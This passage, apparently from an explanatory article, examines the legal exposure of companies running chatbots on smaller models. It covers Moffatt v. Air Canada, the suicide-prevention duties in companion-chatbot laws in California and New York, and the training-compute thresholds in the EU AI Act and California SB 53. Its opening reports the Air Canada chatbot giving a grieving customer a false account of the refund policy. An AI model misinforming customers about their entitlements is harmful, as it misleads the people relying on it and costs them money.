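After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered Air Canada to pay about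 C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal deals with small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case was also about a false statement about a refund, which is much easier to prove than a failure to ask a customer whether they are all right. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the kind of model, so having bought a cheaper one would probably not be a good defence for a company.

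Laws on companion chatbots deal with suicide more directly. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar procedure. Both laws apply to models of any size but exempt chatbots that a business uses only for customer service. They would therefore cover an app that offered friendship through GPT-5-mini but not the phone company's chatbot, which uses the same model.

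California also lets a user who suffers an injury from a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. For a companion app with as many conversations as the phone company, 16 violations at the $1,000 minimum would cancel a month's savings from moving to GPT-5-mini.

### Rules that depend on training compute

Other laws single out the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations.

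A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A 14B model trained on 3 trillion tokens would therefore need about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, which is one-fortieth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk and 1/400 of California's threshold. That is still above 10²³, the level at which the European Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose under its 2025 guidelines. The model's developer would normally have to tell companies that build on it about its abilities and limits, although the EU's AI Act exempts some open models. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk.

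A commercial mini version could be much larger than 14B, and how it was made may matter too. California's definition counts the computation used for the original training run and any later modifications, so a small model made by pruning a flagship arguably includes the flagship's computation, while one trained from scratch to imitate the flagship may not. Outsiders usually can't check, because developers of closed models rarely publish either the computation or the method.

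The answer would change little for the phone company's customer. The main safety duties in SB 53 concern catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so they would not cover a chatbot that overlooked one suicidal customer, even if it ran on the flagship model. The company is more likely to face a claim under ordinary negligence or consumer law, where a court would ask how much care it had taken. Records of a paired test would help the company show that care, unless the smaller model did worse and the company switched anyway.
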